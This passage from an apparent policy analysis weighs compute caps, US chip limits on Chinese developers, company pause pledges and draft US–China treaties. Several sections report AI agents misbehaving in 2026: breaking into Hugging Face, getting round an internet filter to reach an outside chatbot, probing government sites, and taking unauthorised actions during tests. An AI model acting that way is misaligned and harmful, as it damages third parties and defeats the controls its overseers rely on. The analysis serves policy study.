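Whether it could catch up depends on what happened to the chips. Under the group's proposal, companies would keep their chips and could switch them from serving customers to training new models fairly quickly, but under a cap on total compute they wouldn't have the extra chips. Suppose two developers each start with one million H100-equivalents, and one stays there while the other grows 2.5-fold a year. After two years the second has 6.25 million. The first would need another 5.25 million to catch up, more than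 a quarter of all the AI compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, and would have to wait for factories and data centres to supply it.

The United States would also have to know when to resume. Suppose China moves at half speed during a US halt. A US government that believes it leads by six months plans to restart after ten, when it expects to be one month ahead. If the lead was really four months, China will be one month ahead by then. The uncertainty in the group's own estimate is large enough for this to happen, and unreleased Chinese models would be especially hard to judge.

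The loss would matter more if AI began to speed up AI research. If a developer's speed doubles once its AI can do all its software engineering, a rival that reaches this point three months before the former leader will make six months' progress at the old pace in those three months. A leader that had already used up its head start would then have little room to slow down, at the time it most wanted to. The AI Futures Project recognises this risk, and its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing in 2026 would be clearly good or only neutral to slightly good. They all favour trying a moderate version immediately, so that governments and companies learn how to do it.

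### Limits that the United States placed on others

No country has capped its own compute, so the nearest evidence comes from American limits on foreign companies. The Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip imports country by country, provides almost no evidence because no country ever had to keep within its allocation. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the US government published the rule in January 2025 and required compliance from 15 May, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, announced that it wouldn't enforce it. BIS formally withdrew the rule in November 2026, noting that it "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports.

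American officials came closer to a cap on individual companies when they allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip about as fast as the H100 but with more memory. In March 2026, The Business Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia H200 sales at 75,000 per Chinese customer* reported that officials were considering a limit of 75,000 per buyer, less than half of what Alibaba and ByteDance had each privately said they wanted. Comparable chips from Nvidia's rival AMD would count towards the limit. By May the licences included this limit, according to two people quoted in Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). The United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but none had received any.

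Ten companies, each allowed 75,000 chips, could have bought 750,000. *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (ServerNews, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Washington had approved a total of 272,000 by May, including AMD's chips. In July a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in August. It gives the allowance as up to 100,000 per company, most of which must stay outside mainland China, so either the terms had changed or the earlier sources had them wrong.

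By either figure, the companies received far less than the limit allowed, partly because Beijing had discouraged purchases. The limit is therefore weak evidence of how a binding cap affects a developer. It also wasn't a full per-entity cap, because the companies could still add Chinese chips and rent foreign ones.

After BIS barred sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, many of those companies rented time on chips owned by others, which the rules did not clearly prohibit. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. A voluntary cap on ownership would also leave developers able to rent chips.

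BIS issued a rule to close the gap on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone supplying advanced American chips to a data centre outside China now needs a licence if the centre will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100s. The total includes linked data centres that share work. The rule also covers remote computing used to train models for Chinese customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Recommendation systems like those online shops use are exempt.

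The threshold is more than a thousand times lower than a cap of one million H100-equivalents. It is also below the 1,000 H100s that Barnett expects the median improvement in training methods to need in 2028, so it could restrict research as well as large training runs. But it applies only to American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they can still use whatever chips they have at home.

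### Delays from chip limits and from blocked distillation

Reports of delays appeared within days of the new rule. The most detailed, a Reuters report published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the companies. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, spoke publicly to investors, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*.

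| Developer | Delay | Role of chip limits | Role of safeguards against distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) | GLM-5.5, due in November 2026, could slip to early 2027 or later | Could push the launch past the end of the year | Part of the reason it was already late |
| Moonshot | Time between major models could grow from 6 months to 12 or more | Main cause, if the company loses all overseas compute | Has slowed development by an unstated amount |
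| Tencent | Next model likely to take longer | The only cause Lau gave | Not mentioned |

The new rule can't explain most of Zhipu's missed release date. It took effect on 19 November, and VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that operators already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Zhipu had planned to release the model in November, and one of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasing success in blocking distillation. The figures for Moonshot are also forecasts. The company released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, and one source expected the next around the middle of 2027, about six months later than that pattern would suggest.

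Blocking distillation and restricting chips affect different stages of development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation has a nearer-term effect on certain Chinese companies because it disrupts post-training, when developers refine a finished base model. Limits on remote compute would do more damage to the very large pre-training runs behind flagship models. A company that lost access to American models' answers could therefore still train a large base model, but would find it harder to turn that model into a competitive product. If it lost its chips instead, it could keep refining an old base model but could fall behind when rivals trained a new one.

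Chinese developers' reliance on distillation is disputed. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the architecture. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) cites a Reuters analysis of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, which concluded that Chinese models were learning from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models. One of Reuters' sources said Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to use.

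If these reports are right, they support the AI Futures Project's claim that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, though they don't show that China would fall to half speed without it. They also complicate the case for a cap, because if safeguards blocked all copying, China would already be moving at its own pace and an American slowdown would not slow it further. On the group's estimate, that pace is about half speed, so an American developer also moving at half speed would keep its six-month lead indefinitely. Moonshot's switch to other models suggests that complete blocking is unlikely while any leading American company leaves its models open to copying.

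Chip limits had already caused trouble before 2026, but mostly in running models. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* described how Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 to strong test results, then had to admit that its service was very slow. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Tencent now expects training to suffer but expects little harm to its cloud revenue, because it runs its models for cloud customers largely on Chinese chips.

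The companies are also adapting. In November, Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and claimed that a new design let it match models about three to four times its size. Alibaba plans to train its next model on Chinese chips, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), citing a Bloomberg broadcast. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. The companies' responses fit Barnett's argument that researchers with less compute will keep finding better methods, even while the largest models come later.

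### From imposed limits to voluntary ones

Moonshot's forecast is the closest thing to a measurement of how much losing compute slows a developer. If each major release is an equal step forward, going from one every six months to one every 12 would halve Moonshot's rate of progress, as in the opening example of the capped leader. But the forecast doesn't specify how much compute Moonshot would lose, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of a cap of a given size. The companies also have reasons to choose their explanations carefully. A firm with a late model may prefer to blame the US government, and Tencent was addressing shareholders when it described its cloud business as safe.

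These companies trail the frontier, so when they lose chips they can still copy from developers ahead of them. The United States, as the leader, would have less to copy if it capped itself, so a given percentage cut in compute might slow it more. But it would start with several times as much compute as China and could choose a ceiling far above 750 H100s, which would leave much more room for research.

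Evasion makes the imposed limits look weaker than a cap that a company wanted to keep. A researcher on the Bloomberg broadcast estimated that about a third of the AI compute inside China came from chips brought in by circumventing the rules, though the figure was very uncertain. A company that capped itself sincerely wouldn't smuggle chips. But a national cap that American developers opposed could lead them to rent capacity abroad, as Chinese developers did in Malaysia.

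Limits imposed on a country also push it to build its own chip supply. Lau told investors that the new restrictions would probably speed up the development of Chinese chips. An American cap wouldn't push China in this way, but it would reduce demand from Nvidia's largest customers, and Nvidia would look for other buyers. If export controls didn't hold, some of the chips that American developers gave up could end up training their rivals' models.

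## What AI companies did when they slowed down alone or offered to if others did

The Chinese developers that expect delays lost access to chips because of US government restrictions, while American developers have sometimes chosen to slow down. They have paused training, held back finished models and promised to stop if their safeguards did not keep up. None has capped its compute, and all could keep buying chips throughout. Their record is still the closest thing to a test of whether a company that slows down first falls behind and whether its rivals slow down too.

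### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2024). The policy sorted models by level of danger and listed the safeguards each level needed. Anthropic promised to stop scaling up or delay release if it became able to train a more dangerous model before the required safeguards were ready. The promise applied regardless of what rivals did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

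Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies had all followed Anthropic's example within a few months. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. But governments were also asking companies for such policies, and Google DeepMind's appeared days before an AI summit in Seoul where companies promised to write them. Anthropic's example may have helped, but the timing doesn't show how much was due to it and how much to the governments' requests.

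In October 2024 Anthropic added a wider exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. It promised that if it did so, it would publicly acknowledge how high the risk had become and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect in February 2026 and removed the duty to pause. According to Firstpost, the old rule required Anthropic to pause or delay training when a model's abilities exceeded the company's safety controls. According to Attack of the Fanboy, Anthropic now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believes that it is leading and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping training wouldn't help anyone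 and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Kaplan gives the same reason that leads a developer in the two-developer game to support a joint cap but oppose going first. A lone cap hardly lowers the risk if an uncapped rival builds the dangerous system anyway. The new condition also resembles the finding by Roussel and colleagues that a state far enough ahead should pause even while its rival races on. But Amodei himself puts the leading American companies only a few months apart. If two level companies both adopted Anthropic's rule, neither would have to delay, even if they agreed that the danger was serious. Each would also judge for itself whether it was leading.

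In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic now had "no commitments, only statements of intent". He thought it better to end the experiment openly than to pretend it was working, but he regretted the loss because Anthropic had treated breaking its earlier promises as a serious matter. He also argued that a company should say so when a commitment depends on what others do. Anthropic had never announced a pause under the old rule, so nobody had learned what the company would have to give up to keep it.

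### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie their safeguards to rivals

By April 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written similar exceptions. These clauses concern safeguards against misuse, theft and loss of control. They don't mention how much compute a company may use.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This clause may change, since Axios reported in August 2026 that the company planned to revise its rules (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

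In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopt them. It therefore recommends them to the whole industry and warns that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too. It doesn't name those developers or set a test for when enough of them have acted.

OpenAI's clause works like the threat in a repeated game, because the company starts with its safeguards in place and relaxes them only after someone else's lapse. The requirement to stay above the careless rival also keeps two companies with the same clause from lowering their safeguards in response to each other. If protection runs from 0 to 10 and two such companies are both at 8, neither can cite the other as a reason to go lower. If a third company releases a comparable system at 3, both could drop to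 just above 3, as long as they judged that the overall risk wouldn't rise much. Google DeepMind's wording would let a company wait for the others and never put its safeguards in place.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Companies slowed down several times in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong.

| Slowdown | What set it off | Length | Cost, in the company's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held back its Mythos model | The model's skill at hacking | February to June | "A significant chunk" of a lead of several months |
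| Anthropic paused outside hacking tests and higher-risk training | Its models' unauthorised actions during tests | Several weeks for the training | – |
| OpenAI paused training of models meant for deployment | Its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face | Two weeks | – |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent's evasion of internet controls | From September until new safeguards were ready | "A real competitive cost" |
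| OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failure to stay reliably within authorised tasks | Open-ended | – |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model | No incident | At least six weeks | "Substantial" |

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI then stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

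OpenAI went further in September 2026 and paused training of its top models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got round a filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

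Anthropic disclosed its first training pause at the start of September. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it had stopped external hacking evaluations of unreleased models after three incidents and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the disclosure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, noted that Anthropic was the second leading company to reveal such a pause. Each company was responding to its own agents' behaviour, so the order doesn't show that Anthropic was following OpenAI.

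Anthropic's later delay is the better test of slowing down first, because the company says no incident caused it. On 30 November Amodei announced that pre-training of the next model had slipped from November to January, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with progress on safety. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

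Amodei called six weeks a substantial loss because, he said, the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is about 12–23% of that lead over China, but the actual loss was smaller because only pre-training stopped and Anthropic could keep improving its existing models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was raising its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

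Rivals did not visibly wait for either company. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three days before OpenAI's September pause became public, and released two more models on 9 November, while OpenAI was still withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, a partisan site that opposes Amodei's proposals. Google says the last of them ranked first on an independent index of coding agents. These releases don't measure what Anthropic lost by its delay, since a model that starts pre-training in January instead of November would not reach customers until months afterwards.

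Investors did not treat the delay as a serious cost. Anthropic's shares, first sold to the public on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement. Index funds may have caused part of the rise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that they had to buy the shares because MSCI was adding the company to its stock indexes that day.

Tech Trenches also doubts that outsiders can tell whether the delay happened. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and the company itself decides when its safeguards are good enough. In October, Anthropic had told investors in the risk section of its share prospectus that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that some part of the schedule did move, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

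A rival deciding whether to follow has the same problem. It can see that a release is late, but not whether the company delayed training on purpose or how it used its chips in the meantime. A company with a million H100s could postpone one training run and use the chips for smaller experiments without breaking any promise.

### Outside evaluators, the part that rivals copied

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. They would have ongoing access much like an employee's, and would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, both during training and on finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally and asked governments to require it of other leading companies.

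Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised to allow independent evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support for Amodei's proposal, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman's promise is the clearest case in 2026 of a rival matching a unilateral pledge. But giving evaluators access is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than losing months of development, so the promise is little evidence of whether rivals would match a cap.

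In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, written after the November announcement, thezvi credits both companies for letting evaluators in but finds that neither has given them the promised employee-like access, because they have trade secrets to protect. An inspector checking a compute cap would need less access, and chip counts and cloud contracts reveal less about how a company builds its models than its training methods do.

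Amodei attributes rivals' imitation to what he calls a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) describes him asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice. He admits that a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the field. Competition for recruits can spread practices that attract them, but a cap that left researchers with fewer chips for their experiments might drive recruits away.

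### Offers that depend on others

Most of the companies' proposals from the second half of 2026 would slow AI only if others joined or governments required it.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Does it depend on others? |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* employee letter | The pace of AI development | Yes, through government action |
| Amodei's coordination among democratic countries' companies | The rate of "unchecked" AI progress | Yes |
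| Anthropic's 14-day waiting rule | Use of a new model to build later ones | No, though Amodei wants a longer wait for everyone |
| Pachocki's common limits | Capability, measured partly by perplexity | Yes |
| Altman and Brockman's standards | How far AI exceeds people, and progress past set thresholds | Yes |

None of these proposals would limit the chips a company holds. Amodei came closest in June 2026, when *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory testing by outsiders for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. A company could train any number of such models, provided they passed.

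Supporters of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which had 1,134 signatories by The Next Web's count, said that nobody would slow down unilaterally. In 2026, companies did so for some weeks, mostly after an incident. The signatories wanted a longer and more general slowdown, which no company has tried alone.

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already pledged in June to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed the pledge at the time, arguing that Anthropic would never have to keep it because one of the rivals would never slow down. The pledge didn't list which companies counted as rivals, so a refusal by any one of them could keep it from taking effect.

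In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing could provide that time without the companies losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that companies should start setting standards together without waiting for a law, while the United States keeps its limits on chip sales to China.

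By November he was asking for legislation to restrict recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. The AI Futures Project tested a much stricter rule, under which companies could use only models at least nine months old in AI research.

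Amodei continues to reject a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and companies can build it safely. Only the concern about authoritarian states depends on what others do. Mowshowitz therefore asks him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined, a question Scott Alexander first raised. If Amodei wouldn't, he has objections to a joint pause beyond a lack of trust, and better inspection wouldn't change his mind.

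OpenAI's proposals use a different measure. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, proposed that developers commit to not crossing common limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Business Standard reports that he wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity but didn't specify the first limit or when it would start. He warned that AI could speed up its own development as early as 2027. Altman endorsed the idea.

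Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 at one point in a text and 1/8 at the next. The geometric mean of the two is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4, as if the model were choosing each time among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Better models score lower, so Pachocki's limit would set a minimum perplexity.

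A perplexity floor would stay effective longer than a fixed compute cap, because better training methods would only bring developers sooner to the point where they had to stop. But a floor would not restrict how many chips a company owned or how many copies of a permitted model it ran, so companies could keep building up compute and move very quickly once the limit was relaxed.

Perplexity would also be easier to manipulate. Memorising the test passage lowers a model's perplexity without making the model more capable, so the companies would need to test on text that no model had seen. Reinforcement learning and access to tools can also make a model more capable without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Pachocki wanted other measurements alongside perplexity.

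On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want adjustable limits on how far superintelligent AI exceeds people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may not be able to control something vastly beyond their understanding. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, they propose testing monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing.

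Altman and Brockman present OpenAI's September pause as a reason for shared standards, writing that the company paused without knowing whether others were working to comparable standards. They did not put a figure on the cost of the pause or announce a new one. They decided to publish the company's progress on perplexity, which is commercially sensitive, as a first step towards a common measure. In an accompanying post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

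A workable conditional commitment would name every company that must join, set a numerical limit and give a date by which others must accept. None of these offers does all three. Pachocki and Altman could set the level of the first threshold without anyone else's agreement, and say that OpenAI would observe it if Anthropic and Google did too.

### Why antitrust law complicates a joint limit

Any company may slow down on its own, but an agreement between competitors to slow down raises legal problems. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as one of the worst kinds. An agreement to train fewer models, delay releases or buy fewer chips could look like a bare agreement to limit output.

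A safety motive may not protect a joint cap from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the defence that competition itself was unsafe. Companies defending a joint cap would be making a similar argument, though they could point out that they would still compete on safety standards.

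Public conditional offers carry some antitrust risk even if no one accepts them. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to signal how a price war with its only rival could end. A promise to cap compute if four named rivals do so would have a very different purpose, but it would also be a public offer that depends on what rivals do.

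Asking together for a law that imposes the limit is legally safer for competitors than making a pact among themselves, because American courts generally protect joint lobbying. By November 2026 lawyers were publishing advice for companies considering such pacts, for example *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

Amodei conceded in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He has since called for a narrow waiver that would let competing developers coordinate on safety measures. According to PYMNTS, lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms.

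How far that objection applies depends on what the waiver would allow. A limit on only the most capable models would restrict the leading companies and give smaller developers time to catch up, but a joint standard that required expensive audits of everyone could shut the smaller ones out. Under a compute cap, companies that agreed to buy fewer chips could also end up selling less computing time at higher prices. Legislators could reduce these risks by limiting the waiver to named safety measures, giving it an end date and keeping prices and customers out of the talks.

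### Critics who want less restraint, and critics who want more

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded to calls for an industry-wide slowdown by implying that it was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). On this view, each company can hold back a model when it finds a problem, without a joint limit. He wasn't responding to a proposal for a compute cap.

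His argument is strongest when a company can see the danger in its own model and would bear most of the harm. Neither condition held in July. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face until Hugging Face had disclosed it, and the victim was another company. Amodei fears that a more capable group of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage across the internet, most of which would fall on people other than the developer.

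Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to leaving the decision to officials. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that Amodei gives no thought to keeping regulators in check, and that companies able to afford large legal teams would end up writing the rules aimed at them. He was criticizing Amodei's legislative plan, but the objection would apply at least as strongly to a per-entity cap, because whoever set the cap would decide how large each company could become.

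Others think the companies are offering too little. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams (2026), said that nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agreed with much of the November essay but distrusts Anthropic. He noted that the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would override some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Until Anthropic backs a bill like the one Amodei describes, Bullock's evidence about its conduct deserves more weight than the essay.

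The AI Futures Project makes the most direct case for going first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown by American companies alone cannot be enough. He recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. His plan resembles Bush's 1991 withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, except that Bush gave up weapons he no longer much wanted.

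## How draft treaties and bills tie one side's limits to the other's

Lifland's plan would lead to a negotiation between the United States and China, and researchers have already drafted text the two governments might sign. Scher and colleagues wrote the fullest draft, which has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Any such treaty has to specify who must join before the limits take effect, what the limits apply to, how members treat outsiders, and how a member can leave.

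### A draft treaty built around two countries

The draft makes the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council, which governs by consensus. Either country can veto decisions of the technical body that sets the detailed rules. Several deadlines are counted from the day the agreement enters into force. For example, each country has 120 days to register its clusters of AI chips. The draft doesn't specify which countries must ratify the agreement for it to enter into force.

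Scher and colleagues think no agreement would work without both the United States and China. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about everyone else, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The limits could therefore start once both had ratified, with other states joining later. Requiring every founder to ratify is much less risky with two founders than with the 44 states that must ratify the nuclear test ban.

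Taiwan, whose status China disputes, makes most of the world's AI chips. The drafters suggest copying its arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The draft limits individual training runs rather than companies, and would make runs above 10^24 FLOP illegal. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so each government could veto the other's medium-sized projects. Developers could keep using existing models but could add no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training to them. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is about three times the main limit.

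The lower figure is why the draft allows up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Better training methods would let the same chips train more capable models, so the draft also bans research that makes training much more efficient. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed about 7.2-fold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

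The draft does not set a per-entity cap. A company could own any number of chips if it kept them in monitored facilities and used them for permitted work, such as running existing models. The closest provision lets the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. That would slow everyone's growth without dividing the supply, so the United States and China would avoid an argument over ratios like the one that dominated the naval talks.

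Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. Even between members, sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consent, because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though members could stop this too.

If there is credible evidence that any country is trying to build superintelligence, a member may go beyond trade penalties and take "Protective Actions" against it, including cyber-sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. These are meant as a last resort after sanctions, and other members promise not to treat them as aggression. A government that accepts that superintelligence is this dangerous may find the provision reassuring, but one that doesn't would be agreeing in advance that rivals may bomb its data centres.

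A member may leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, the same wording as in the test ban treaty. During that year it must send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment out of the country or destroy them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found little precedent for this. At the end of 2025, the rule would have required the five big American companies alone to give up about 14 million H100-equivalents. Facing losses that large, a government that wanted to leave would be more likely to break the agreement than to give notice.

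### Limits that wait for danger, or for nobody

In 2025 Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would put training above a compute threshold under strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk became unacceptable. The condition is the danger of the AI rather than which countries join, so the proposal resembles an if-then commitment that several countries adopt together. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the treaty also provides for mutual verification, which would tie each member's restraint to the others'.

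Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes fixed ceilings in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten list them as 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for processing speed, with lighter regulation starting at 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP/s. The processing limit equals the speed of about 100,000 H100 chips, or 50,000 if measured with 8-bit numbers. It applies to running an AI system, not to the total hardware a company uses, so a company could run several systems at once.

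Aguirre's reasoning doesn't require a treaty first. He argues that nobody could control the most advanced AI, so it would take power from whoever built it. If he is right, a government has reason to restrict its own developers whatever its rivals do. In the two-developer game, this means believing that L is above 190. A state could impose many of the measures at home, such as licences for developers, approval before large training runs and a registry of chip locations. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the measures don't include on-site inspections, chip export controls or searches for hidden sites. The rules would give little protection to a country that expected its rivals to cheat and thought the danger smaller.

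The AI Futures Project, whose domestic proposal would divide companies' compute between uses, has also published an international plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

Readers discussing Plan A on LessWrong after its publication described it as letting the world keep adding data centres while governments hold back improvements in algorithms, so it isn't a compute cap. One commenter preferred a variant, "Plan A*", that would let algorithms improve but tightly restrict the supply of compute. The commenter thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another participant ranked the variant among about five alternatives that could compete with the published plan. Like the limit on chip production, Plan A* would restrict the total supply without setting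 a share for each company or country.

### Conditions in national law

Most existing rules on AI compute apply regardless of what other countries do. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, in force until January 2025, required companies to report large training runs. Neither limited how much compute anyone could use, and Ansari points out that both relied on figures that developers reported themselves.

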